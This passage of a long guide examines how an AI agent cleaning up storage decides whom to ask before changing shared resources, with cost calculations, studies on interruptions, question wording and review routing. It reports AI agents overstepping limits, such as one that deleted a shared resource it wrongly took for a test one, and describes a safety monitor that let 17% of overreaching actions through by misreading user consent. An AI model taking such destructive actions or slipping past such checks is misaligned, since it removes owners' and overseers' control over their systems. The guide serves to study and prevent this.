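The opposite mistake, where the owner asks to keep a table nobody needs, does much less harm because the company just pays for some unneeded storage. Owners do sometimes claim to need things they don't, as Microsoft found with its servers. But even if the owner wrongly says "keep it" in 30% of the cases where nobody needs the table, asking is still worth 0.22.

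Often the person asked doesn't know the answer. If the agent then leaves the table alone, and each question takes 0.42 hours, asking is worthwhile only when there is at least a 46% chance that the person can answer. Messaging someone who has only a slight chance of knowing is therefore not worth the interruption.

### Asking first, and approvals nobody reads

Some people would rather have agents ask before any change they can't undo than calculate whether asking is worthwhile. One good argument for such a rule is that an agent may not realise it is uncertain. The agent at PocketOS, by its own account, assumed that its deletion would affect only the test environment. An agent that puts the chance of harm near zero will calculate that there's no point in asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also says that agents sometimes take dangerous actions because they mistake a shared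 resource for a test one, or another person's branch for their own. A fixed rule to ask before deleting would still work in these cases, because the agent only needs to recognise that it is about to delete something.

The argument against asking about everything is that people stop reading the questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks its user for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and that they pay less attention over time to what they are approving, which it calls approval fatigue. Asking too often can also lead users to turn the prompts off altogether, as some have done.

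The 93% approval rate doesn't show how many prompts people approved unread. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, and a careful user would have accepted those too. Measuring inattention would require knowing how many of the accepted actions users should have refused, and Anthropic doesn't give that number. The prompts also go to the person who set the task, often one after another. A finance analyst who hears from an agent twice a year has little reason to approve its question without reading it, but a platform team that gets forty clean-up requests every Friday is in much the same position as Claude Code's users.

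The simple rule leaves out fatigue. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, but a run of trivial questions can both take up time and make a later approval unsafe to rely on. If the run raises the chance that somebody overlooks a dependent from 5% to 20%, the value of the next important question falls from 0.31 to −0.21.

Anthropic responded with a mode in which a second model decides whether riskier actions may go ahead. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. The second model's default rules block changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. It stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

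In Anthropic's tests, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. A request to cut storage costs could easily be misread in the same way. Anthropic says the mode doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

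If someone can undo a change before it hurts anybody, asking about it mostly tires the person who has to answer. If nobody can, the possible harm outweighs one more interruption, and the agent should ask. The owner will answer more carefully if the agent hasn't already asked them about everything else.

### Batching and question budgets

An agent can interrupt people less by putting several questions to the same person in one message. Suppose the clean-up finds eight old tables, and one person probably knows about all of them. Eight separate questions would take 3.36 hours at the rate used above. If one message takes 0.42 hours for the interruption and another three minutes of thought for each table, the total is 0.82 hours, or about 0.10 per table. It then becomes worth asking about smaller tables too, because each one added to the list takes only three more minutes.

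Batching questions works only if the person reads the eighth line as carefully as the first. If they would overlook a dependent 5% of the time when asked about one table at a time, the saving from batching disappears once the list raises that to 14%. A batch should therefore be short, and any irreversible deletion should have its own message. Batching also delays the answers, which is acceptable for a storage clean-up that can wait until next week but not for a disk that is about to fill up.

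When the message arrives also matters. In the field study, people in neighbouring cubicles listened for the end of a phone call before they interrupted each other. An agent can't hear that, and written messages interrupt people too. Email notifications accounted for 14.5% of all interruptions in Mark's slides. A message may do less harm in the morning, though the evidence is weak. Some workers in the field study saved demanding tasks for the end of the day, and people worked for nearly 15 minutes at a stretch in the afternoon, compared with about 11 in the morning. DX also suggests that teams take more care over interruptions in the afternoon.

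A question budget, which limits how many questions an agent may ask, is hard to set. When Dong and colleagues tested fixed numbers of questions on the guessing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored best with 20 questions when the penalty per question was 0.01, but with 10 when it was 0.05. At the higher penalty, asking 20 lowered the score from 8.30 to 6.00. With the value-of-information rule, the model scored about 9.1 at that penalty and asked an average of about 11 questions per animal and 8 per diagnosis. A budget is therefore more useful as a maximum than as the number of questions an agent should aim to ask.

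Before it starts, the agent should set a ceiling on how many people it will ask, because the rule looks only one question ahead. Suppose the agent asks the engineer who built events_daily_v1, and he doesn't remember who used it. The next calculation leaves out the time he has already spent, so a question to marketing analytics again looks worth 0.49. After three unhelpful replies, the agent's colleagues have spent more time on the table than deleting it could save. The agent should also treat each "no idea" as a sign that the next person may not know either.

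Question budgets work better when they limit how many questions a person receives rather than how many an agent sends. Twenty agents that each ask one question a week can still send the same engineer twenty. The company must also decide what an agent does when the budget runs out. The safe default is to leave the table where it is. If the agent may instead go ahead without asking, running out of budget lets it delete the table, which is worth −2.6 in this example.

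Nobody at the company has given the agent permission to archive other teams' tables, so it has to ask before archiving events_daily_v1. It can ask one person, and a second if the first doesn't know.

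## Writing the question

The agent can afford to ask one person about events_daily_v1, or two at most, so its message has to bring back an answer it can act on. Suppose it writes to the manager of marketing analytics, the team that may have inherited the table. The quickest version would be:

> Hi! I'm cleaning up old tables in the warehouse. events_daily_v1 looks unused, OK to delete?

The manager could read and answer this in ten seconds, but she can't tell who wants the space, why she was asked, or how hard the writer has looked for users. She has to guess or write back to ask.

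### What the message has to contain

To decide without doing research of her own, she needs:

- the exact resource, with its full name, its size and a line on what it holds, since she may know it only as "the old events table";
- the proposed change and what it would do to anyone who uses the resource;
- who asked for the change and why, in case she knows a better way to get the same result;
- what the agent has checked, with dates and links;
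- what it could not establish;
- whether anyone can undo the change, how long that takes, and for how long it stays possible;
- the decision she has to make;
- the date by which the agent needs it;
- what the agent will do if nobody replies (whether silence ever entitles it to go ahead is a separate matter).

The dates a log covers matter more than they seem to, because "no reads" alone sounds final. If the agent writes "no reads between April 27 and May 10," anyone who knows about a quarterly report can see that the log missed the end of the quarter.

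The line on undoing the change is easy to get wrong. If archiving events_daily_v1 also stopped the job that fills it, staff could restore the old rows but not the ones the job never wrote, so the message has to cover the job as well.

### Evidence from bug reports and hospital handovers

This list rests more on common sense than on experiments. The closest evidence comes from bug reports, whose writers also ask a busy stranger to deal with something they have found. *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) surveyed experienced developers and bug reporters on three open-source projects and kept 345 consistent responses. Developers found the steps to reproduce a fault most helpful, followed by stack traces (a program's record of where it failed) and test cases. Their most common problem was incomplete information, which one developer said caused more delay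 than wrong information.

The reporters mostly knew what developers wanted. Their ranking of the most helpful items had a correlation of 0.84 with the developers' own, where 1 is perfect agreement. But what they supplied had almost no correlation with what developers found most helpful, apparently because the most helpful items were also the hardest to collect. An agent has less reason to leave such items out, because it can copy the table's full name, the query it ran and the dates of the log with almost no effort. Its nearest equivalent to the steps that reproduce a fault is the search itself, which the reader can repeat or find a gap in.

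*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) cites a later survey of 74 developers at six organisations, who also ranked the steps to reproduce first by a wide margin. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) recommends a compulsory template for bug reports and notes that it makes more work for the reporter. This extra work is small for an agent, so a company could reasonably give all its agents a template for their messages to owners.

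Still, developers read bug reports because fixing bugs is their job. Answering the agent isn't the marketing analytics manager's job, so the manager will give up on a long message sooner. Google's Sensenmann is a closer comparison because it sends engineers proposed deletions they never asked for. Norman says that if a description is too short, many people can't find what they need, and if it is too long, nobody reads it. He recommends putting the detail behind well-labelled links, and adds that some engineers need reassurance that they can roll a deletion back. His advice comes from one team's experience rather than a controlled test, but the team has sent a great many such requests.

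Hospitals use fixed formats when one clinician passes a patient's care to another. In one format, SBAR, the speaker gives the situation, the background, an assessment and a recommendation. *Structured patient handover in high-risk areas* describes a comparison of two hospitals in which the rate of reported communication errors was 11% with SBAR and 31% without it. The hospital with SBAR had also trained the whole team, handed out pocket cards and put up posters, so the lower rate can't be credited to the format alone. The evidence that SBAR makes patients safer is still of low certainty, although people widely assume that it does, as Müller, Jürgens and colleagues (2018) note in *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety*.

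Even within medicine, the results may not carry over between kinds of ward. *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation* points out that most of the evidence comes from adult patients or mixed teams of professionals, not from children's nurses. The results are even less likely to carry over to an agent writing to someone who has never heard of the format. SBAR puts the recommendation last, which works when the listener hears the whole handover. A reader may stop after two lines, so an agent should put the decision and the date in the subject line.

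### "Do you own this?", "Do you use this?" and "May I change this?"

An agent that asks a manager "OK to delete?" about a table is asking three questions at once. Her yes could mean that she owns the table and approves, that her team doesn't use it, or only that she doesn't mind. Even when the agent asks the questions separately, it can mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

| Question and answer | What the agent has learned | What it may wrongly conclude |
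|---|---|---|
| Do you own this? "No." | Somebody else has to approve the change | This person doesn't use the table |
| Do you own this? "Yes." | This person can probably approve the change | They know everyone who reads the table |
| Do you use this? "No." | This person doesn't knowingly read it | Nobody reads it, or this person has agreed to the change |
| Do you use this? "Yes." | The change would affect them | They own the table and can approve the change |
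| May I archive this? "Fine by me." | This person has no objection | The owner has agreed |

The finance team would rightly deny owning events_daily_v1, but an agent that asked only about ownership before changing the table would break the team's quarterly report. Finance might also deny using the table, because its staff know the report but have never seen the table's name. A question to them should describe the data instead: "Do any of your reports count what customers did on the website each day?" Marketing analytics may never read the table but still want to keep it, for example because the team promised to look after it for another team.

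An agent should also find out how a shared resource is used before asking its owner for permission to change it, and include what it learns in the request. In the online shop, the payments team can approve a new field name in the shipping-rates file, but its decision should depend on what the warehouse says about the parcel labels. If one person may know about both use and permission, the agent can ask everything in a single message to avoid interrupting them twice, as long as each question has its own line and "don't know" is an acceptable answer.

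### Closed and open questions

A closed question offers a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. It is quick to answer, and a one-word reply is hard to misread. It also suits the value-of-information rule, which needs a list of possible answers. But the agent can list only the answers it has thought of. The manager might want to keep the last two years of data and drop the rest, or copy the monthly totals into a small table first. If the agent asks only "May I delete it?", she may say no, and the company saves nothing, or she may say yes because deletion is close enough to what she wants, and lose the totals.

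An open question, such as "What should happen to this table?", leaves room for those options but takes more thought to answer, so a busy reader is more likely to put it off. The reader may also reply with only the first thing that comes to mind. According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, but often mention just one when asked a typical opening question such as "What can I do for you today?"

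When the agent asks about the decision, a short list of options ending in "something else" has most of the benefits of both open and closed questions. An open question is better for finding out who uses the table, because the agent has no good list to offer. A question like "Which reports or jobs use this table?" also can't be answered with a careless yes.

### Leading wording

"This looks unused, OK to delete?" gives the manager a conclusion before she has seen any evidence. It is easier for her to agree than to make a case for keeping a table she may barely remember. She may also assume that the agent checked more than two weeks of logs before calling the table unused.

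Small changes of wording can have large effects on answers, at least in a doctor's surgery. In *Reducing Patients’ Unmet Concerns in Primary Care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) compared doctors who asked patients whether there was "something else" they wanted to discuss with doctors who asked whether there was "anything else". *Changing one word in a question from the doctor can dramatically reduce patients' unmet concerns in primary care* reports that, among patients who had listed more than one concern in a survey before the visit, 90% said yes to "something" but only 53% to "anything". Asking about "anything" left about as many unmet concerns as the control group had, and neither question made visits longer.

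Patients talking about their own health are in a very different situation from a manager answering a message about a table, and nobody seems to have run the experiment on workplace requests. The gap is still large enough to justify care with the wording. In the staff-hours example, where nobody can undo the deletion, asking is worth `0.49 − 3.51m` staff-hours, where *m* is the chance that the person fails to mention a dependent. If colleagues behaved like the patients, *m* would be 0.47 with "anything", making asking worth −1.16 staff-hours, and 0.10 with "something", making it worth 0.14.

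Asking "Is there something that still uses this table?" encourages people to answer yes, so it may turn up uses that don't matter, but that is less harmful than missing an important one.

Wording can also discourage some kinds of answers. Robinson and Heritage (2016), in *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns*, studied videotapes of 144 visits and found a bias against raising problems that a doctor had already diagnosed. Similarly, "Are you using this table at the moment?" could lead an owner to leave out a report that last ran in April, so the question should mention uses that happen once a quarter or once a year.

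### Saying that an AI agent is writing

The message should also make clear from the start that an AI agent wrote it, though this may make it less welcome. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025) found in an experiment with 261 people that disclosing AI involvement generally made writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosure reduced trust. But the effect doesn't always appear. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment in which an "AI-generated" label made no significant difference to how accurate or credible readers found a text.

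Much of the loss seems to come from doubts about sincerity, which matter little in a question about storage. Nakano and colleagues found the steepest drops in social and interpersonal writing, and smaller ones among readers who knew more about AI. University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a survey in which 1,100 professionals judged a congratulatory message. When a supervisor had used light AI help, 83% thought the supervisor was sincere, compared with 40% to 52% for heavy help. The university suggests that AI is better suited to routine messages such as meeting reminders. These studies mostly concern people who used AI to write, so they can't show how colleagues treat an agent that writes under its own name. Colleagues might trust the agent more because it isn't presenting its writing as a person's work, or they might find it easier to ignore.

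Disclosing that the question comes from an AI agent is worth the risk because it changes how the reader should answer. A colleague who writes about an old table probably knows some of its history, whereas an agent may know only what it found that morning. A reader who realises this is more likely to mention things that a colleague would already know.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) asked Microsoft staff about good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of those who answered, 64% said the sender should read and verify the work first, and 19% complained of senders who left them the checking or rewriting. Only 12% mentioned disclosing the use of AI, and 5% wanted to know what the sender had checked. Another 5% rejected special disclosure or thought that not using AI was the real lapse. Because the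 question was open-ended, the low figures count only people who thought to mention a point, not everyone who would have agreed with it if asked.

Fourteen respondents singled out notes such as "AI-generated, please verify", which one of them described as subcontracting the work to the reader. An agent that writes "I may have missed something, please check" does much the same. Naming the reporting tool the agent couldn't search helps far more. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a cover note for AI-supported work, stating who is accountable, what the AI contributed, what someone has checked, what remains unresolved and what the sender wants done. Their suggestion is close to the list above, but they haven't tested it either.

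The message should also name a human contact who knows about the task and can stop it. When the Microsoft staff explained why they rated AI lower on qualities such as owning an outcome, 59% said that accountability had to stay with people. A familiar name may also make the reader more willing to engage. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of AI stand-ins for managers, found that workers were more comfortable with the stand-in when they already trusted the manager. They also worried about being unable to tell the manager and the agent apart, so the agent should name its requester without writing as if it were that person.

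The requester may want to see the message before it goes out. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose agent for five tasks, and drafting email was the only one where their wish to approve the agent's actions exceeded their trust in it, though the sample is very small. Approving every message would take up much of the time the agent is supposed to save, so the requester could approve the first message of a clean-up and let the agent use it as a template for the rest.

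### A better message about events_daily_v1

Suppose the requester is called Helen Brandt, it is Monday, May 11, and the agent has confirmed how the archive works with the warehouse's on-call engineer. It could write:

> **Subject: Archive or keep the old growth-data table events_daily_v1? Answer needed by May 22**
>
> I'm an AI agent working for Helen Brandt, who has asked me to cut storage costs in the data warehouse. She knows I'm writing to you and can stop this at any time (extension 4471).
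>
> I'd like to move the table events_daily_v1, which holds 3 TB of daily records of what customers did on our website, to archive storage. I wouldn't delete anything, and the job that fills the table would write to the archive instead. Queries on the table would fail until someone restored it, which takes about two hours of work and is possible as long as we keep the archive.
>
> The owner tag names the growth-data team, which no longer exists. When that team closed, someone suggested that yours take over its tables (link), but I found no reply from your team.
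>
> I found no reads in the query log from April 27 to May 10, and no code that reads the table (links). I can't see earlier reads, including those at the end of the last quarter, and I can't search the reporting tool or people's spreadsheets.
>
> 1. Did your team take over this table? (Yes, no or don't know.)
> 2. Which reports, jobs or people use it, including any that need it only once a quarter or once a year?
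> 3. If it is yours, should I archive it, leave it where it is, or do something else?
>
> If I don't hear from you by Friday, May 22, I'll leave the table where it is and tell Helen that the question is still open.

The poor message calls events_daily_v1 an old table, which doesn't help the manager if she has never seen the name. The better one mentions growth-data in the subject line, because she is more likely to remember the team than the table. It also explains why the agent picked her, so she can say if the handover never happened. She might have replied to the poor message with a polite yes even if she had no authority over the table.

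The agent has replaced "looks unused" with two searches, including dates and links, followed by what they couldn't cover. The mention of the last quarter may remind her of finance's quarterly figures if she has ever seen them. The agent also asks to archive the table instead of deleting it, so if she mistakenly says yes, the result would be about two hours of work instead of 40.

The better message replaces "OK to delete?" with three questions, so the agent can't mistake a yes to one for a yes to the others. The recipient can answer the questions about ownership and the decision in one word each. Only the question about users takes thought, and it is the one the agent most needs her to think about. The poor message leaves out the date and what happens if she doesn't reply, so she can't tell whether it can wait until she is back from holiday.

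The better message is much longer and takes about a minute and a half to read. If that is too long for her, she can reply after reading only the subject line and the numbered questions, and the agent could move its search details behind a link. The agent should keep the sentence about what it couldn't check in the message itself, since few people will open a link to look for gaps.

The message depends on the recipient. The engineer who built events_daily_v1 has moved to another team and can't approve anything, so the agent would leave out the questions about ownership and archiving. It would tell him that it found his commits in the folder of code that fills the table, and ask what the table was for and who used to read it.

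## Choosing whom to ask and through which channel

The agent has drafted a message to the manager of marketing analytics but hasn't decided how to send it. It could send a direct message, post in a shared channel or file a ticket. The choice affects how soon she answers, who else sees the question and how many people stop work to read it. The agent should also check whether somebody else could answer with less disruption.

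### The order in which to ask

For a routine question about a shared resource, an agent can work down this list until it reaches someone who is able to answer:

1. the requester;
2. the owner's intake queue, if the owning team has stated how it wants to receive requests;
3. a named individual;
4. the owning team's channel;
5. the person on call, but only if waiting would itself do harm.

The agent should ask the requester first, because the task is already theirs. Helen Brandt can't approve changes to another team's table, but she may know who inherited it, or decide that the saving isn't worth pursuing. *CODEOWNERS for the Fleet*, a tianpan.co blog post about reviewing agents' code, argues that the person who launched an agent should approve its change before anyone else has to look at it. Until then, other teams should treat the agent's review request as if it hadn't been sent.

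An agent should try a team's intake queue before writing to a named individual, because the queue lets the team decide who handles interruptions. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* recommends making tickets one person's full-time job for a set period, ideally a week, so that the others can work undisturbed. An agent defeats this arrangement if it skips the queue and writes to an engineer known to be helpful. Google estimates that a 20-minute interruption to project work costs a couple of hours of productive time. This estimate comes from a manager's experience and is far above the 0.42 hours used earlier. If it is right, interrupting an engineer's project work to ask about events_daily_v1 would cost more than deleting the table could save. The person on ticket duty would lose little more than the time it takes to answer.

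The agent should write directly to a person when no team queue suits the question. The engineer who built events_daily_v1 may be the only person who remembers what it was for, and his new team isn't responsible for it, so the agent should write to him rather than to that team's queue. Marketing analytics has no queue, so the agent should write to its manager.

### Five channels compared

| Channel | Usual speed | Who sees the question | Lasting record | Disturbance |
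|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Minutes to days | One person | Poor, because nobody else can find it | One person, often at once |
| Open channel | Minutes, or never | Everyone in the channel | Searchable, but soon buried | A little, for many people |
| Ticket | Hours to weeks | Usually the whole team | Good, with a status and a history | Low, if someone is on ticket duty |
| Review request | Hours to days | The reviewers and others with access to the code | Good, and attached to the exact change | Moderate, because someone has to read the change |
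| Page | 5 to 30 minutes | The person on call | Good, in the alerting system | High, and possibly at night |

The times for tickets and pages follow Google's guidance. The other entries are rough estimates, and they will differ between companies.

A review request has to be attached to a code change. If the company defines its tables in a repository, an agent that wants to remove one can propose the edit that would do so and request a review. The reviewer then approves that exact edit, which is harder to misread than "fine by me" in a chat.

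An agent can also combine channels. If the manager approves the archiving in a direct message, the agent should copy her answer into a ticket, because the next person to ask what happened to the table won't have access to her messages.

### The bystander effect

The *bystander effect* is the tendency of each member of a group to leave a request to the others. When twelve people read a question in a team channel, each may assume that a colleague knows more about it. Similarly, according to O'Reilly's *Being on call*, alerting everyone amounts to alerting no one unless there are fewer than three people to alert.

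Engineers at Meta often ask a whole team to review a change, sometimes because they don't know who on the team would be best. In spring 2023, Rigby and colleagues tested a remedy by dividing 12,500 code authors evenly into two groups. When authors in one group sent a change only to a team, the software also assigned one person, chosen at random from the three its recommender ranked highest. Changes by these authors spent 11.6% less time in review, which includes waiting and active reviewing but not the time authors spend reworking their code.

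Reviewers didn't spend measurably less time looking at each change, so they don't seem to have rushed. One developer worried that the assignments would take time away from other work, but the researchers found no significant slowdown in changes that already had a named reviewer. Meta now assigns a person to every change that would otherwise go only to a team.

The experiment can't show how much of the time saved came from overcoming the bystander effect, because Meta both named a person and chose someone its model predicted was likely to respond, and either could have helped. The researchers measured how quickly people reviewed the changes, but not whether they made better decisions.

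The person who would respond fastest may not be the one who knows the resource best. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (2026) that Meta's engineers complained that the existing tool for recommending code reviewers often chose people without the right background for risky changes. Meta had trained it to predict who would take any action on a change. The researchers built a new tool that favours people who have recently done substantial work on the files, and tested it on more than 5,000 risky changes. The people it recommended left 9.94% more comments and gave 7.77% more approvals than those chosen by the old tool.

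When an agent asks about a deletion, someone who knows the affected table is more useful than someone who answers quickly. The agent should also make it easy for that person to decline. Meta, for example, lets people pass a risky review to a colleague and give a reason, such as being unavailable or lacking context.

Google and Meta both want one person to be responsible, but they differ over how to choose that person. Google puts a single engineer on call, partly to avoid the bystander effect, and tells managers to stop assigning tickets to random team members, a practice it calls "extremely disrespectful of your team's time". That advice appears to conflict with the 2023 result, but reviewing code is ordinary work for Meta's engineers, while a random ticket may interrupt someone who has set the day aside for a project. An agent should therefore name whoever is on ticket duty, if the team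 has such a rota, and otherwise someone likely to know the answer.

### The case for asking in the open

A post in an open channel can reach people who depend on the resource but didn't turn up in the agent's searches, while a direct message reaches only people the agent already knows about. Other readers can also correct a wrong answer or point out that the resource has moved to another team. The thread stays searchable, so the next agent may not need to ask again.

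The evidence for these benefits is thin. Google's *On-Call* describes a related practice at Evernote, which makes a note-taking app. When a problem can wait until the next business day, Evernote's monitoring system emails the team and posts in a shared channel, and the problem gets a ticket. This shows that one company finds it useful to combine a visible notice with a lasting record, but it doesn't show how often people respond who weren't known to depend on the resource.

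Open posts also take more staff time than they seem to. If 50 people each spend ten seconds on one, the company loses 0.14 staff-hours. In the earlier staff-hours example, a post before an irreversible deletion would save at least as much time as it took if it raised the chance of hearing about an existing dependent by four percentage points. A post before archiving would never save that much, because a missed dependent would take up only two hours. But the agent would have to announce the archiving anyway, so that people who find the table missing know where it went. Posting beforehand takes about the same amount of time and gives them a chance to object.

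Some questions don't belong in an open channel. If the agent finds a payroll archive that anyone in the company can read, a restricted ticket is a safer way to ask who owns it than a public post, which would draw attention to the exposed files.

### Posting openly and naming one person

The agent can get most of the benefit of both approaches by posting in an open channel and naming the person who should answer. For events_daily_v1, it could post this in the channel for people who use the data warehouse:

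> I'm an AI agent working for Helen Brandt (extension 4471). **@Maria Keller**, did marketing analytics take over the old growth-data table events_daily_v1? If so, may I move it to archive storage? Please answer by Friday, May 22. The details are in the thread. **Everyone else**, reports that count what customers did on our website each day may use this table. If you have one, please reply in the thread, even if you run it only once a quarter or year.

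The full message from the previous section goes in the thread, so most readers see only a few lines. Maria Keller, the manager, knows that the agent expects an answer from her. The other readers are asked a separate question, because otherwise they might assume that her reply would cover them. The bystander effect could still keep some of them quiet. For example, an analyst may assume that whoever runs the quarterly report will mention it.

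If someone else writes "I think that one's dead" before Keller answers, the agent shouldn't count that as approval, but it could ask that person how they know.

Naming a person and making the question public have not been tested together in an experiment like Meta's. The Meta experiment supports naming a person, but it was about code reviews. The case for making the question public rests mainly on reasoning.

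### Why the best expert shouldn't get every question

An agent that always asks the most knowledgeable person will soon overload a few people. When an engineer answers a question about old tables, the next agent finds his answer, ranks him higher and asks him again. Twenty agents using the same ranking method will all choose him, whereas employees would probably start with different people they know.

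Review work is already unevenly distributed without agents. Rigby and colleagues cite research on open-source projects in which the top 20% of reviewers did about 80% of the reviews. They also cite a study at Google which found that code authors chose men as reviewers more often than women. A recommender trained on past choices would repeat this bias.

In the winter of 2023, Rigby and colleagues tried to spread the work at Meta, in an experiment with 28,000 authors. They took the top five reviewers from the existing recommender and adjusted each person's score for how much time they had spent reviewing in the past week:

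`adjusted score = expertise score / e^(0.1 × recent workload)`

Suppose two engineers could both explain the old growth-data tables. The first has an expertise score of 0.9 and has answered eight questions from agents this week. The second has a score of 0.6 and has answered two. If workload is the number of questions answered this week, their adjusted scores are 0.40 and 0.49, so the agent should ask the second engineer. If both had answered the same number, it would ask the first.

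In the experiment at Meta, the top recommended reviewer's workload fell by 18%, but workload across the top three did not change significantly. The top recommendation was right less often, by about five percentage points, and reviews took no less time. An earlier test of the formula on 1.2 million past reviews had suggested that workload would fall by 73% and accuracy by 21 points.

The forecast was far off because authors could ignore the recommendation. When the software first listed someone who had a light workload but lacked the relevant knowledge, authors looked further down the list. They picked the first name for 20% of changes, down from 30%. Meta still adopted the new ranking because it spread the work somewhat more evenly.

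An agent that automatically messages the first person on the list doesn't make that correction. It might spread the load more than happened at Meta, but also ask the wrong person more often. It should adjust for workload only among people it already has good reason to ask, and the workload figure has to include questions from all the company's agents.

Two other companies had tried something similar. According to Rigby and colleagues, Microsoft adjusted its reviewer recommendations to account for how many reviews each person had open, and reported that reviews took 14% to 21% less time, depending on the project. Meta couldn't reproduce the reduction. Microsoft didn't report what happened to reviewers' workload, so we can't tell whether its method spread the work better.

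In a test on past data at Ericsson, a tool for recommending reviewers ranked a suitable reviewer between second and third on average. But after examining 47 changes by hand, the company concluded that the tool reduced neither the time to complete a review nor the workload, and decided not to introduce it. The three attempts give an agent little reason to expect faster answers from spreading its questions among more people. The main reason to spread them is fairness to the people it keeps asking.

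An agent can divide its questions among several people only when any of them could answer. If Maria Keller's team owns events_daily_v1, a less busy manager in another department can't approve a change to it.

### A change that touches many owners

Ownership files cause a different problem when an agent edits code across a whole company. tianpan.co describes an agent told to replace every outdated logging command. It changes files in 400 directories in an afternoon, and GitHub requests reviews from 40 teams. None of the teams expected the change, and the requests come from a bot account.

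The scenario's figures are illustrative, but the scenario follows from how CODEOWNERS works, in that only teams that own a changed file get a review request. In the online shop, an edit to all the files would send requests to the platform, infrastructure, payments and finance teams. Nobody would get a request about the generated prices.

People can also flood reviewers with changes. Wright explains in *Large-Scale Changes* that better tools at Google made it easy for one engineer to produce a huge number of edits, which colleagues across the company then had to review. According to tianpan.co, agents extend that ability to anyone who can describe a change, though the site doesn't measure how often people do this.

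Google responded with an approval process for changes too large to submit in one piece:

1. The author writes a short document giving the reason for the change, the number of pieces it will produce and answers to likely questions.
2. The owners of the software interface that is changing review the proposal.
3. A committee of about a dozen experienced engineers discusses it and may suggest a different approach, or say that the clean-up isn't worth the trouble.
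4. The author generates the edits, usually with an automated tool.
5. A program called Rosie splits them by project and ownership, tests each piece and sends it to a suitable reviewer.
6. Rosie submits each piece separately once it has approval.

Rosie uses the OWNERS files to choose reviewers for each piece of a change, giving more weight to people who are likely to be able to judge that piece. It also limits how many pieces of one change can be waiting at a time.

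Often, though, the committee sends all the pieces to a single "global approver", who can approve changes anywhere in the repository. Wright says this takes less work for most mechanical changes because one expert can learn what the edits should look like, use a tool to approve those that match, and examine only the exceptions. Google found that local owners tended to only glance at such changes because they trusted the engineers who made them. It now asks local owners only when it needs their knowledge of the code, not just their permission.

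Local owners can question a change or appeal to the committee, but they can't veto the whole effort. Wright reports that appeals are rare. *monorepos and forced migrations*, a commentary on Google's practice, objects that whoever changes an interface must update the code that uses it but isn't responsible for making sure that code still works. Google runs every test that depends on the edited files, but a team with poor tests might still have to fix code that the change broke.

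Chromium's public process, described in *Chrome Large Scale Changes*, requires an author to get committee approval if the work will split into 30 or more separate changes. Authors can ask for a global approver for safe or trivial changes of any size. If the same people own all the affected files, the author can simply talk to one of them.

tianpan.co also wants one team to approve the rule behind a mechanical change, with spot checks on the results and a period in which other teams can object. But the blog opposes splitting a change by team, because the migration may stop halfway. Google's experience suggests a way round this: splitting the edits doesn't require splitting the decision. Rosie can submit a thousand pieces separately after one person has approved them all. Google also gives the job to a central team that has a reason to finish it.

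One approver can act for everyone when the same decision applies everywhere, tests would catch most mistakes, and the company has given that person the authority. Replacing a logging command can meet those conditions. Deleting forty tables that appear unused usually can't, even if the agent chose them by one rule, because whether each deletion is safe depends on who uses that table. The agent should group the tables by owner and ask each owner about theirs.

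### Why routine questions shouldn't page anyone

Google's on-call engineers should have no incidents in most shifts, according to the company's *Being On-Call*. An engineer can handle at most two in a 12-hour shift, because each takes six hours on average, including the follow-up work.

An agent's question would take far less than six hours, but many agents might page the same rota. If twenty each did so once a week, its engineers would receive an average of 1.4 extra pages per 12-hour shift. Google warns that frequent low-priority alerts tire people and can lead them to give serious ones too little attention. An engineer whose last three pages were about old tables might be slow to respond to a real failure.

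Google's examples of problems that warrant paging someone are a network outage that is costing the company revenue, which needs a response within five minutes, and a stuck system for processing customer orders, which needs one within 30. Failing backups of a database for a service that hasn't launched get a ticket, which someone handles during working hours. A question about archiving a table is no more urgent than those backups, so it can wait until working hours too.

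To decide whether to page someone, an agent should consider what would get worse if nobody replied until the next working day. For events_daily_v1, the company would only pay for one more day of storage. If the warehouse's disk were going to fill up in two hours and stop every report, the agent should page the on-call engineer to ask for more storage, not for permission to delete another team's table.

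The engineer on call can still answer routine questions through a channel that doesn't interrupt them, such as a ticket. Google's on-call engineers may work on tickets when no alerts are coming in, so a ticket is a good way to ask how the archive works. The agent should check the ticket's priority before sending it, because some systems page the engineer for high-priority tickets.

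## Handling silence, wrong recipients and unclear answers

The agent posted its question to Maria Keller on Monday, May 11, and asked for an answer by Friday, May 22. By the end of the first week, neither she nor anyone else in the channel has replied. The agent has to consider why before it does anything else.

### What silence can mean

| What may have happened | Signs the agent can check | Next step |
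|---|---|---|
| She is away | An automatic reply, leave in her calendar, no activity anywhere | Ask her deputy, or wait until she is back |
| She is overloaded | She is active, but other requests to her are also waiting | Send one reminder |
| She is the wrong person | Only an old record or a guess links her to the resource | Try the next candidate |
| She never saw the message | It bounced, or she seldom reads that channel | Use another channel |
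| She has no objection | None | Treat it as consent only if a rule allows that |

Tacit assent is the hardest of these to detect, because the thread is empty whether the recipient read the message and was happy with it or never opened it.

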